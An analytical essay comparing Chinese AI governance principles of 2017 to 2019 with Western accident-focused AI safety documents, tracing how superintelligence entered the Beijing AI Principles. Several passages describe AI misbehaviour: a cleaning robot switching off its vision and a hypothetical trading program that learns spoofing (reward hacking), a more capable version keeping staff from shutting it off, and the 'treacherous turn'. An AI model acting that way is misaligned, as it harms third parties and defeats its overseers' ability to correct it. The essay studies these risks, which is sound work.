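The eighth principle, on agile governance, is mainly about finding and resolving risks promptly without holding back innovation. Its last sentence calls for continuing to research and anticipate the potential risks of future, more advanced (*geng gaoji*, 更高级) AI, to ensure that AI always develops in a beneficial direction.

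*Geng gaoji* means "more advanced" or "higher-level". DigiChina's translation, "increasingly advanced AI", suggests continuous progress, while the official English has a "higher level of AI". The Chinese phrase only makes a comparison, presumably with the AI of 2019, so it covers a better scan program as well as a machine more capable than any person. The committee did not name general AI or superintelligence. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* had named both three weeks earlier, in a clause that also moves from research on potential risks to keeping AI "always" beneficial. Zeng and Huang were involved with both texts, so the committee may well have adapted the Beijing clause and dropped the two terms, but there is no direct evidence of this.

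Even without the names, the sentence goes beyond the 2017 Plan, whose only stated long-term concern was social ethics, by raising concern about what more capable AI might do. It also differs from CAICT's 2018 argument that AI was risky largely because it was immature. If immaturity were the only problem, more advanced AI would need less research on its risks.

The committee used "ensure" and "always" for future AI, but "gradually" for the systems of 2019. "Ensure" is a strong commitment, but the only action the committee attached to it is research. It did not say who should do the research, or whether anyone should delay a system if the results were worrying.

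The versions differ in their final words. The Chinese text in a Sun Yat-sen University reprint has a direction "beneficial to humanity" (有利于人类). DigiChina's translation has "beneficial to society", and the official English version, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation reposted, has "beneficial for human society". "Humanity" is the more likely reading, because China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeats the formula almost word for word, with a direction beneficial to "the progress of human civilisation". The reprint could contain copying errors, however, so no interpretation should rely heavily on this one word. "Humanity" fits concern about a danger to everyone slightly better than "society" does, but officials also use it in routine phrases about shared prosperity.

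The longer 2021 norms omit the reference to more advanced AI. Article 8 calls for research on the potential risks of AI development in general, along with monitoring and early warning.

Some members of the committee were later more specific under their own names. Huang and Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) with five colleagues. They traced the risks to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people might be unable to control. They proposed assessing a system's abilities, motives and behaviour, and strictly limiting its basic values. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng discussed the possible impact of superintelligence and why safety should be the top priority. Both publications came after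 the Governance Principles, so they are better evidence of how Huang's and Zeng's public positions developed than of what all seven members meant by "more advanced" in June 2019.

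## Why do the Beijing AI Principles mention general AI and superintelligence?

Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing Principles, had already recommended in print that AI principles cover general AI and superintelligence. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles from around the world, found that most left out both subjects, and recommended "long-term planning" for them. The last of the 15 Beijing Principles, released about five months later, is titled "Long-term Planning". Other influences on this principle, including the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, are harder to establish.

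### "Control Risks" and "Long-term Planning"

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* contain seven principles on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Each has a short title and one to three sentences of text. Most could appear in any Western list, such as those saying that AI should benefit people and the environment, respect privacy and dignity, and include people whom technology tends to leave out. The Chinese title, 人工智能北京共识, means "Beijing Consensus on AI", which stresses agreement among the signatories more than the English title does.

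The fourth principle, "Control Risks", is the closest to the official phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". It calls for continuous efforts to make AI systems more mature, robust, reliable and controllable, to ensure the security of data, the "safety and security" of the system itself, and the safety of its surroundings.

If a thief copies customers' addresses from a delivery robot's memory, the robot's data were not secure. If a hacker takes the robot over, or a bad update freezes it halfway across a road, the fault is in the system itself. If the robot runs over someone's foot, it is unsafe for its surroundings. Even perfect encryption would not make a robot safe on a pavement if it were too heavy and too fast.

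The English version of the Beijing AI Principles distinguishes "safety" from "security" unusually carefully for a Chinese AI document of this period. Chinese can use *anquan* for both, so Chinese readers may have to infer the distinction. Zeng and colleagues had already counted the two as separate topics in their 2018 comparison, with "safety" covering testing, verification, controllability and human control, and "security" covering cyberattacks and hacking.

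In the Beijing AI Principles, "controllability" has its engineering sense, because it applies to AI systems and appears next to robustness and reliability. The Principles do not require that a person be able to stop a system, and they do not connect controllability with superintelligence, which they mention only in the fifteenth principle.

Another principle, "Be Ethical", calls for AI that is trustworthy, transparent, explainable, traceable and auditable, among other things. Three weeks later the expert committee combined much of this with "Control Risks" in its own principle on safety and controllability. Of the eight properties in the committee's principle, only "supervisability" was not already in the Beijing text. The overlap is probably due to shared authorship, since the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, describes Zeng as one of the main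 drafters of the committee's text as well.

"Long-term Planning" encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence", general AI and superintelligence, and recommends considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. It does not specify the risks, so the wording could cover human extinction, mass unemployment or a dictator's use of very capable AI.

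The principle uses weak verbs. Research "should be encouraged" and designs "should be considered", whereas under "Control Risks" efforts "should be made". The principle is in the governance section, not the research and development section, and sets no specific requirements for developers. A company could train a far more capable system without violating it, as long as someone, not necessarily the company, was studying the risks.

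"Strategic designs" more likely means advance planning than the technical design of safe machines. The 2018 comparison has a recommendation headed "Long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and its stated purpose was to prepare for potential risks. The Beijing drafters also wanted governance to match AI's state of development, so that rules would not hinder proper use. Together, the two principles suggest doing research first and writing rules later. That order was defensible in 2019, though it works badly if the technology advances faster than rules can be written.

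### What is "Augmented Intelligence" doing in the list?

In English, "augmented intelligence" usually means software that helps people think instead of replacing them. IBM's principles, which Zeng's team discussed in 2018, played down the idea of machines becoming conscious or acting independently, and stressed AI that would "augment human intelligence". It is strange to find such a reassuring term at the head of a list of long-term dangers.

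A translation error is possible. greentfrapp (2019), in *Beijing's AI Principles*, a set of notes by a reader of the Chinese original, found no significant difference between the two versions except for some mistranslations. The notes do not list the mistranslations or comment on this term. The usual Chinese equivalent is *zengqiang zhineng* (增强智能), and *zengqiang* can mean "augment", "enhance" or "strengthen". That allows at least two readings that make more sense than IBM's:

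- **People combined with machines.** The 2017 Plan uses the same word in "hybrid-augmented intelligence", its term for combinations of people and machines that approach or exceed human ability.
- **Stronger AI.** "Enhanced" AI could be a stage between the narrow systems of 2019 and general AI. This would explain the order of the list, but it is not a common name for such a stage.

The first reading is more likely because Chinese AI researchers knew the 2017 Plan's vocabulary well and Zeng later treated enhanced humans as part of the same subject. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a set of slides from 2023 or later, he divided advanced AI into "machine humanization" and "human mechanization". He wanted red lines for humans as well as for AI, and gave the example of an experiment in which one person apparently steered three simulated aircraft at once through a brain-machine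 interface. A planner could reasonably want research on such an interface, since someone could hack it or an army could keep it for its own pilots. But the slides came at least four years after the Beijing Principles, and Zeng may not have had this in mind in 2019.

### Zeng's 2018 comparison

Zeng's team compared 27 documents, of which 13 came from academia and non-profit organisations, ten from industry and four from governments. The researchers chose keywords for ten topics, one of which was general AI and superintelligence. They then looked for related words with word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. They ranked the candidates by similarity and cut the list at the first word whose meaning was obviously too different. They counted a document as covering a topic if it contained any of the remaining words.

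This is a crude test. The starting keywords for advanced AI were only "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". A document that warned at length about machines far more capable than people would be counted as not covering the subject if it used none of these or closely related terms, while one passing mention would count as coverage. The researchers cautioned that low coverage might reflect a different emphasis, not a lack of thought. Still, I find it believable that most documents left the subject out, which gave Zeng a gap to fill.

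The comparison ended with three recommendations, and each has a counterpart in the Beijing text.

| Recommendation, December 2018 | Beijing Principles, May 2019 |
|---|---|
| Academia and industry should give more weight to safety | "Control Risks" |
| "Long-term strategic design" for general AI and superintelligence | "Long-term Planning", with its "strategic designs" |
| A move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" principles | "Harmony and Cooperation", with its "Optimizing Symbiosis" |

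The first match is weak evidence, because almost any set of AI principles mentions safety. The second is much stronger, because the two texts share a lead author and both use "long-term planning", "strategic" and "potential risks" in a passage about the same two technologies. This is about as good as the evidence could be without minutes of the drafting meetings.

A research centre under the Ministry of Science and Technology supported the comparison through a project on "Key issues of Social Ethics for Artificial Intelligence". The 2017 Plan had named "social ethics" as the long-term priority, without mentioning superintelligence. The funding shows that a researcher could study superintelligence under an approved heading. The ministry may not have wanted a recommendation on the subject, since funders rarely dictate the conclusions of research.

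Zeng also had a professional reason to take general AI seriously. According to the Leverhulme Centre, he leads work on a "Brain-inspired Cognitive Engine", an architecture intended as a step towards general AI.

### How much came from Asilomar?

Zeng knew the Asilomar Principles before he drafted the Beijing ones. They are the first item on his 2018 list, and his team discussed their details, including the call to avoid a race, the caution about AI systems that improve themselves, and the distinction between "failure transparency" (finding out why a system caused harm) and "judicial transparency" (explaining an AI system's part in a court decision).

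The remaining evidence of a link between the Beijing AI Principles and the Asilomar AI Principles is their similarity. Both end with long-term issues, name superintelligence and warn against racing. But the Beijing text does not credit Asilomar, and its long-term principle is milder. The Asilomar AI Principles call for planning and mitigation for catastrophic or existential risks, in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict safety and control measures for self-improving systems. The Beijing AI Principles encourage research and do not mention catastrophe. They also include "Augmented Intelligence" and benefit to nature, which have no counterpart in the Asilomar list.

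Zeng could also have found the same concerns in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, another of his 27 documents. The Charter is mainly about general AI and warns that a race in the late stages of its development could leave too little time for safety. According to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, OpenAI published the Charter in Chinese as well as English. Asilomar probably influenced the Beijing Principles, but the texts don't show how much came from Asilomar, OpenAI or Zeng's own thinking.

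### A "malicious AI race"

"Harmony and Cooperation", one of the governance principles, calls for a worldwide system of AI governance that spans disciplines, organisations and regions, partly to "avoid malicious AI race". The word "malicious" is puzzling, because competitors can do a lot of damage without wishing anyone ill. Chinese writers often condemn *exing jingzheng* (恶性竞争, "vicious competition"), such as a price war that ruins every shop involved, and the drafters may have meant something similar. They did not specify whether the race was between countries, companies or laboratories.

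The usual worry about races is that they make AI systems less safe. For example, if two laboratories each expect the other to release a powerful system first, each cuts its safety tests to save a month, and both release something less safe than either would have chosen on its own.

Zeng returned to the subject in a 2020 paper with colleagues in Cambridge and Beijing. According to a summary by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the team argued that competitive pressure between countries could lead to too little investment in safe AI. They also thought that describing AI as a race between superpowers itself threatened cooperation. In a 2026 interview excerpted in China Daily, Zeng made a similar argument about superintelligence. He said that building the first one might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for all humanity would.

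The Principles' call to avoid a "malicious AI race" is in tension with the 2017 Plan, in which the State Council wanted China to lead in AI theory and hold the commanding heights in technology. The two are not strictly contradictory, since a country can try to win without cutting back on testing, and "malicious" leaves room for ordinary competition. But a rival government that read both documents would probably give more weight to the Plan, because it came from China's cabinet.

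### "Optimizing Symbiosis"

The same principle recommends coping with AI's impact through a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". In biology, symbiosis is a close association between different species. The Beijing AI Principles do not specify who or what would be in symbiosis.

At the launch, Zeng applied the idea to human institutions, hoping that organisations and countries would cooperate "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis", according to Xinhua's report in China Daily. That is close to ordinary diplomatic language. His 2018 comparison was more radical, recommending principles that considered both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems", on the grounds that human society was itself changing.

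Zeng developed the more radical version in the later slides. He traced the idea to Confucian harmony and extended it from families, governments and countries to relations between people and AI. He listed three possible roles for AI: tools, partners, and competitors or enemies. He associated the last role with most Western countries, which is a sweeping claim, since many Western engineers regard AI as a tool. He also wrote that aligning AI with human values was not enough, because human values would have to adapt too.

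That is hard to reconcile with "controllable", because people do not have to adjust their values to suit a tool they control. Zeng rejected any surrender of "meaningful and sufficient human control" in one of his slides, but in the long term he envisioned AI as a partner, perhaps a living one. Someone who expects this has a reason to include general AI and superintelligence in a set of principles even apart from their dangers, because people will have to share the world with them.

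### What readers made of it

In the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2019), then policy director at OpenAI, picked out the long-term principle as one of three highlights of the Beijing AI Principles, along with open platforms and education.

TechNode was impressed that the drafters acknowledged the risks of general AI and superintelligence. Three days earlier, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had released its own AI principles, which TechNode called bland and found less substantial than the Beijing text. The comparison is a little unfair because forty-two governments had adopted the OECD text, and it is much easier for a few research institutes to agree to mention superintelligence than for dozens of governments to do so.

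MIT Technology Review found the Beijing Principles "remarkably similar" to Western ethical frameworks. That is true of most of the 15 principles, but the long-term principle was rare by Zeng's count, so the finding does not really conflict with TechNode's praise.

TechNode mainly complained that the Beijing text was another list of "feel-good sentiments", without concrete and technical detail on how to build systems that follow the stated values. The drafters had partly anticipated this, because one of their principles calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields. The complaint is strongest against "Long-term Planning", which has no budget, timetable or responsible institution. greentfrapp also thought the general language might mean the drafters had made little effort. The 2018 comparison is evidence against that, at least for the long-term principle.

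TechNode and MIT Technology Review both brought up Chinese state surveillance. TechNode believed the drafters were sincere but found the text hard to take seriously, given the monitoring of ethnic minorities and a 2018 paper, with funding from a state science foundation, on AI that could identify people's ethnicity. Neither concern depends on future superintelligence, so a reader could see the last principle as far-sighted or as a distraction from existing surveillance.

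### What research followed?

Chinese researchers did more work on the risks of advanced AI after 2019, but it is hard to attribute much of that work to the Beijing Principles.

BAAI would have been the obvious place for such research. Yet Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of three leading scientists' views, concludes that BAAI has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research. It has been more active in bringing people together. In March 2024 it initiated a closed meeting in Beijing, where the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed a consensus statement on AI safety. *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, calls the organiser the "Institute of Wisdom", apparently a literal translation of BAAI's Chinese name.

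Interest in the subject extended beyond BAAI's circle. Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that the study of AI risk should become a specialised field and treated "strong AI" as a major future risk. He thought that existing safeguards, such as ethical constraints and self-regulation by companies, would largely fail to contain it.

#### Huang Tiejun and strong AI

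Huang, BAAI's first dean, had been thinking about machine superintelligence well before the Beijing Principles. Logogram describes a 2015 article in which he saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. He was mostly hopeful, though he acknowledged that people might meet devils instead of angels.

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2021 paper by Huang, Gao Wen and five colleagues, takes several ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong. The researchers concluded that a system's good behavior in early tests may reveal little about how it will behave later. They also explained why goals are hard to specify. A system told to make people smile could stimulate their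 facial muscles instead of making them happy.

Their proposals included explicit rules limiting what a system can do, and outside monitoring that interrupts actions that depart from acceptable values. They wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. They admitted that China was behind the international frontier in this research, and that Chinese academics and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to its safety.

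Logogram found parts of the paper confused, and the criticism is partly justified. The researchers call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way of giving AI human values, but in the next paragraph they write that imitating the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult and that the only way is to emulate a whole human brain. The paper is better evidence that the researchers were concerned than that they had made technical progress.

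A Chinese Academy of Engineering project on the *anquan* and *zizhu kekong* ("indigenous and controllable") development of new-generation AI funded it. The project's title thus covered both machines that might betray humanity and dependence on foreign technology. The project number begins with 2019, the year of the Beijing Principles, but there is no sign that the Principles prompted the project.

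Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By mid-2025, according to Logogram, he preferred speeding up work on defences to slowing AI progress, and compared this to building a stronger shield instead of blunting the spear.

Zhou Bowen, who sat on the expert committee with Huang and Zeng, now runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Logogram rates it among the most active safety research organisations in China, particularly in testing models for dangerous capabilities. Zhou argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" because equal progress on both would form a 45° line on a graph. He began engaging publicly with safety fairly recently, so this is little evidence of his views in 2019.

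#### Zeng's institutes

The continuity is clearest in Zeng's career. By January 2023 he was director of the Center for Long-term AI, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023). SCAI's conference profile *Yi Zeng* (2025) describes him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and founding director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" means ensuring that AI systems that are more capable than people act as people want. These institutes do the kind of work the 2019 principle encouraged, though Zeng might well have founded them without it.

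His warnings also became much blunter. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by an American institute that campaigns against the rapid development of superintelligence, quotes his briefing to the United Nations Security Council, in which he said there was a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term. He signed the pause letter and a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In the 2026 interview he said that the current method of training models on human feedback would probably not work for superintelligence.

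Larger groups have since taken up the subject. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment for the country's governance of the most advanced AI. In late 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, whose contributors included people from BAAI, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the document proposes a UN-centred framework for managing risks from the most advanced systems. A Fudan University report from June 2026 has superintelligence in its title, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026).

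### Was this official concern about superintelligence?

The argument for treating the long-term principle as official is based on personnel and funding. The science ministry helped create BAAI and supported Zeng's 2018 comparison, and Zeng and Huang were on the ministry's expert committee. TechNode wrote that the ministry had very likely approved the text, but offered no evidence. State universities and academy institutes publicly endorsed the document, and their leaders are unlikely to have signed it if they thought mentioning superintelligence would get them into trouble.

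But an endorsement covers all 15 principles at once, so a university president who cared about privacy and open platforms could sign without having a view on superintelligence. TechNode also listed Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers, but the signatory in the drafters' release note is an industry alliance, so there is even less reason to attribute a view on superintelligence to those companies.

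The expert committee's text of June 2019 is the best evidence against the claim. The committee's members had the Beijing wording available, and two of them had close ties to BAAI. They kept most of the technical properties and the idea of research on future risks, but dropped both terms. Nobody has publicly explained the choice. Other members may have found the terms too speculative, or the committee may have wanted a phrase that would not become outdated. Tan Tieniu had told the national legislature eight months earlier that talk of robots enslaving people was bad for AI's development, so an advisory body had some reason to be cautious.

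The ministry's text did not repeat the concern about superintelligence stated in the Beijing AI Principles. Huanqiu reported that Vice-minister Li Meng cited the committee's principles as China's position in a speech that October at BAAI's own conference.

The subject has since become more acceptable in the official press. A commentator for the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng about superintelligence in 2026. China Daily printed excerpts from the interview with a note that the views did not necessarily represent its own.

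## How does this differ from treating AI safety as accident prevention?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) gives the clearest statement of the accident framing. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when people give a machine learning system the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make other mistakes in building it. Within four months the White House had reprinted the paper's main examples. The Chinese texts of 2017 to 2019 cover many of the same problems, but they also include dangers that involve no mistake by a designer, such as mass unemployment, and they give the government a larger role in dealing with them.

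### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, describes engineering failures in which a system designed for some task does something harmful that its designer did not expect. It illustrates five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
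| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | The robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | Checking every decision would cost too much | The robot cannot ask about every object, and throws out a phone with the sweet wrappers |
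| Safe exploration | The system has to try things out in order to learn | The robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Real conditions differ from those in training | Habits from the office are dangerous on a factory floor |

Nobody in these examples wishes anyone harm, and the remedies are changes to the robot or its training. To prevent side effects, for instance, a designer could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for changing the room:

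reward = reward for cleaning − λ × *d*(room now, room at the start)

Here *d* measures how different the room is from its original state, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called this approach "very naive". The penalty applies to every change, whoever makes it, so the robot would have a reason to stop people from moving their own furniture. This safety measure could therefore make the robot harder to live with and control. A better version compares the room with what it would have been like if the robot had done nothing. But inaction can also be dangerous, because a robot carrying a heavy box can injure someone if it suddenly stops acting.

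Control is a minor theme in the paper. It mentions work on making sure that a machine does not block a person from shutting it down, and calls this an interesting problem in its own right, but does not include it among its five problems. It also notes that machines in direct control of something like an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" supports work on privacy, security, fairness and economics, but treats accidents as a separate class of problem. It also sets aside scenarios about superintelligent machines, which it says could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". The paper leaves these scenarios out to make progress easier, but still expects its five problems to matter more as AI improves.

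### The White House reports of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is a survey of AI policy with 23 recommendations. The council coordinates science policy across the US government. A companion document, NITRD's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, sets priorities for federally funded research. (NITRD is the programme through which the government manages its unclassified AI research.)

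Amodei spoke at one of the workshops that contributed to the survey, and the council quoted all five of his team's problems at length. The council thought a major difficulty was moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where it encounters things nobody anticipated. For example, a robot could be superhuman at finding dirt and still fail to keep a wet mop away from a socket.

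As one remedy, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested making a long list of bad outcomes and writing specialised tests for each. The council gave the example of a photo-captioning program that labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". The developers had tested the program, but its high average accuracy hid the problem. Testing it specifically on human faces might have revealed it. The council also wanted AI developers to learn from people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges, and to create "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

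A survey by the US National Science and Technology Council used the phrase "safe and controllable" nine months before the 2017 Plan. The council wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners cannot achieve "justified confidence" that it is both safe and controllable. There is no sign that the Chinese drafters borrowed the phrase, and Chinese bank regulators had been using the equivalent term, *anquan kekong*, since 2014. But the American sentence is stricter than anything in the Governance Principles because it sets a condition for release, while the Principles call only for AI systems to "continuously improve" their controllability. The survey was not a law, however, and the council did not say who would enforce the condition.

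NITRD put safety and security together in one of its research strategies. A system needs assurance before widespread use that it will operate safely and securely, "in a controlled manner". NITRD gave four reasons why this is hard:

- The environment may have too many possible states for anyone to test.
- A system that learns after release may become difficult to predict.
- The programmed goals may not match the intended ones.
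- People may respond to the system in different ways.

All four fit the accident framing because each can cause harm without an attacker, though only the mismatch of goals necessarily involves a wrong objective.

### The OECD's version includes misuse

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has a principle on robustness, security and safety. Under it, AI systems should work appropriately in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" and pose no unreasonable safety risk.

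The word "misuse" takes the principle beyond accidents in the strict sense. If children like to ride on a delivery robot, its maker can foresee this and should make sure the robot doesn't tip over, but the maker is not responsible for every imaginable abuse. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a commentary on the text, defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. It points to consumer protection law as an existing source of rules on which safety risks are unreasonable, and leaves governments to decide how far those rules apply to AI.

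The OECD said that the people who build and run AI systems should keep records that make the results traceable, and should manage risks in every phase of a system's life. These risks include privacy and bias as well as safety and digital security. The Governance Principles are similar and also call for traceability and robustness.

G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text at their Osaka summit in June 2019, the same month the expert committee issued its own principles. China's government therefore supported wording based on the OECD's at about the time its experts were repeating "safe, reliable and controllable", and apparently saw no conflict between the two.

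### Five points of comparison

The table compares the general tendency of the two groups of documents. Most of its entries have exceptions.

| | Accident framing | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Mistakes in design, training or testing; for the OECD, also foreseeable misuse | The same mistakes, plus deliberate misuse, social disorder, threats to the state and foreign dependence |
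| What needs control | A particular system | The development of AI in 2017; also AI systems by 2019 |
| Who has control | Designers, operators and users | Mainly government in 2017; also developers and operators by 2019 |
| Main remedy | Better objectives, testing and safety engineering | Supervision, accountability and punishment, supported by testing |
| Long-term risk | A subject for research, with little effect on policy | "Social ethics" in the 2017 Plan; research on more advanced AI in the 2019 texts |

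The two approaches differ most clearly when a system works well but still causes harm. Suppose a company sells a translation program that makes no mistakes, and thousands of translators lose their jobs. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces accidents to "poor design", so it would not count these job losses as an accident. In the 2017 Plan, however, the State Council called for "safe, reliable and controllable development" partly because it expected "changes in employment structure".

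American officials also addressed unemployment. The National Science and Technology Council gave the economy its own chapter, warned that low- and medium-skill workers might lose jobs or wages, and promised a separate study. It also included sections on fairness, cybersecurity and weapons, but it did not put any of these subjects under "Safety and Control". Much of the apparent difference is therefore in how officials grouped the problems, since *anquan* can cover several subjects that the Americans put in separate chapters.

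Two of the Chinese concerns, dependence on foreign suppliers and political stability, have no close counterpart in the Western documents. The council wanted to monitor AI abroad for "early warning of important changes", but it was worried about being surprised by foreign progress rather than losing access to foreign chips. American companies supplied much of the technology that Chinese officials worried about depending on, so Washington had less reason to share the fear. CAICT included political stability among its six types of risk, whereas the OECD said that AI should not damage "human rights and democratic values".

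The American council applied "safe and controllable" to "a system", while the 2017 Plan applied the Chinese phrase to "development" and to applications. A single company can make its own system controllable, but it cannot control the development of a whole technology, which requires some kind of authority. This contrast had faded by June 2019, as the fifth of the Governance Principles begins with "AI systems".

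In the Western documents, the party in control is usually whoever builds or uses the system. The American council left deployment decisions to "practitioners", and the OECD addressed "AI actors", meaning people and organisations with an active role in a system's life, including its operators. NITRD also listed qualities of complex systems that people trust, such as manual controls for vehicles. One of these qualities is being "recoverable", meaning that the user can take back control when desired. None of the three main Chinese texts states this idea of human command as clearly, although the industry alliance's draft pledge of 2019 does.

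The American government approached AI through the products that contain it. The council advised officials to start with the rules that already covered a product, such as a car or a drone, and to ask whether AI made them inadequate. It also wanted them to consider lowering the cost of any new rules that would slow useful innovation. China's State Council wanted to supervise AI itself, from the design of algorithms to their use. A Chinese maker of self-driving cars could in principle answer to a transport regulator for its cars and to another authority for its algorithms.

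The remedies follow from these choices. Better training objectives can stop a robot from breaking vases, but they don't help translators who need new work. In the 2017 Plan, the State Council asked for "forward-looking prevention and restraint guidance", which in the rest of the text means forecasting, supervision, retraining and punishment. The Chinese approach also includes engineering. The State Council called for testing platforms in the same Plan, and the industry ministry set error limits for programs that read medical scans.

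### A trading program that moves the market

A hypothetical firm trains a program to trade copper futures and rewards it for profit. During training, the program learns a trick that nobody at the firm asked for or has noticed. It places buy orders for 2,000 contracts, other traders take this for real demand, and the price rises by 20 yuan a tonne. The program then sells 100 contracts it already holds, each for 5 tonnes of copper, and cancels its buy orders before anyone can fill them. Each round earns an extra 100 × 5 × 20 = 10,000 yuan, at the expense of whoever bought at the inflated price. When people do this deliberately, it is a form of market manipulation called spoofing.

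This is a clear example of an accident. The objective measured only profit, not the effect on anyone else, so the harm to other traders is a negative side effect. If the firm wanted the program to profit by forecasting prices well, the trick is also reward hacking.

The firm could change the objective, for example by charging the program 6 yuan for each contract it cancels. The trick would then cost 12,000 yuan and earn only 10,000, but a smaller version might still be profitable. If cancelling 1,000 contracts raises the price by 15 yuan, the program gains 7,500 yuan, pays a penalty of 6,000 and comes out 1,500 ahead. A higher penalty would stop that as well, but it would also discourage ordinary trading, because honest traders cancel orders too.

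Alternatively, the firm could penalise the program for moving the price away from what it would have been if the program had done nothing. This applies the cleaning robot's improved penalty to a market. The firm would have to estimate that hypothetical price, because nobody can observe it.

Moore's advice would help before release. Spoofing is a well-known kind of manipulation, so it belongs on any list of bad outcomes for a trading program. The firm could write a test for it, and if serious doubt remained after testing, the program would stay off the market under the American council's standard.

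The accident framing helps much less if an employee discovers the trick and the firm decides to keep it, because the harm is then no longer unintended. The OECD's reference to misuse would cover this case better, and a government that already bans manipulation could simply enforce the ban. The framing also fits poorly if 50 firms' programs all sell at once, because the market may crash even though no program has done anything its designer would consider a mistake.

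A Chinese official following the 2017 Plan would be more likely to start with the market. The Plan lists economic security among the things AI could affect, so a crash is an *anquan* problem whether or not a designer made a mistake. The Plan's monitoring system might detect a pattern across many firms. Under the Plan's two tiers of supervision, the program's designers would answer for their work and a regulator would watch how the firm used the program. The traceability in the Governance Principles would help an investigator link the cancelled orders to a particular version of the program. An official worried about supplier independence would also ask whether the program relied on foreign software.

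None of this explains why an honest firm ended up with a program that looks dishonest. The trading program is reliable and may be very robust, since the trick works day after day. The offences in the 2017 Plan involve people misusing AI, and at first nobody at this firm has done so. Switching to Chinese software would not help, because a Chinese program with the same reward could learn the same trick. CESI's 2018 white paper on standards is a partial exception, because it addressed the goals of AI systems, but it gave no method for writing better goals.

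Suppose that a much more capable version of the firm's trading system learns that it earns nothing while switched off, and finds ways to keep the staff from switching it off. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions this problem, and the Chinese industry alliance's draft pledge called for people to be able to take over promptly. The 2017 Plan does not address it. Regulators could order the firm to stop trading, but the order would be of limited use if the firm could not carry it out.

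### Long-term risk in the American reports

The tidy contrast would have Western governments thinking only about vases and wet mops. In fact, NITRD included a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" in its plan for safety research. It considered the possibility that AI systems might eventually rewrite their own software in substantial ways, and called for research on four subjects:

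- systems that monitor themselves for consistency with their designers' original goals
- ways of confining a system so that it does not get out while people are still evaluating it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- values that a system provably cannot change by modifying itself

This is more specific than any long-term passage in the three main Chinese texts, because it names a mechanism and suggests technical work on it. But it is only one paragraph in a research plan, and the plan sets no budget or deadline for that work.

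The companion survey expressed less concern. In it, the National Science and Technology Council described a scenario in which people lose control of superintelligent machines and might even become extinct, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued mainly that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears are justified. In its view, the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

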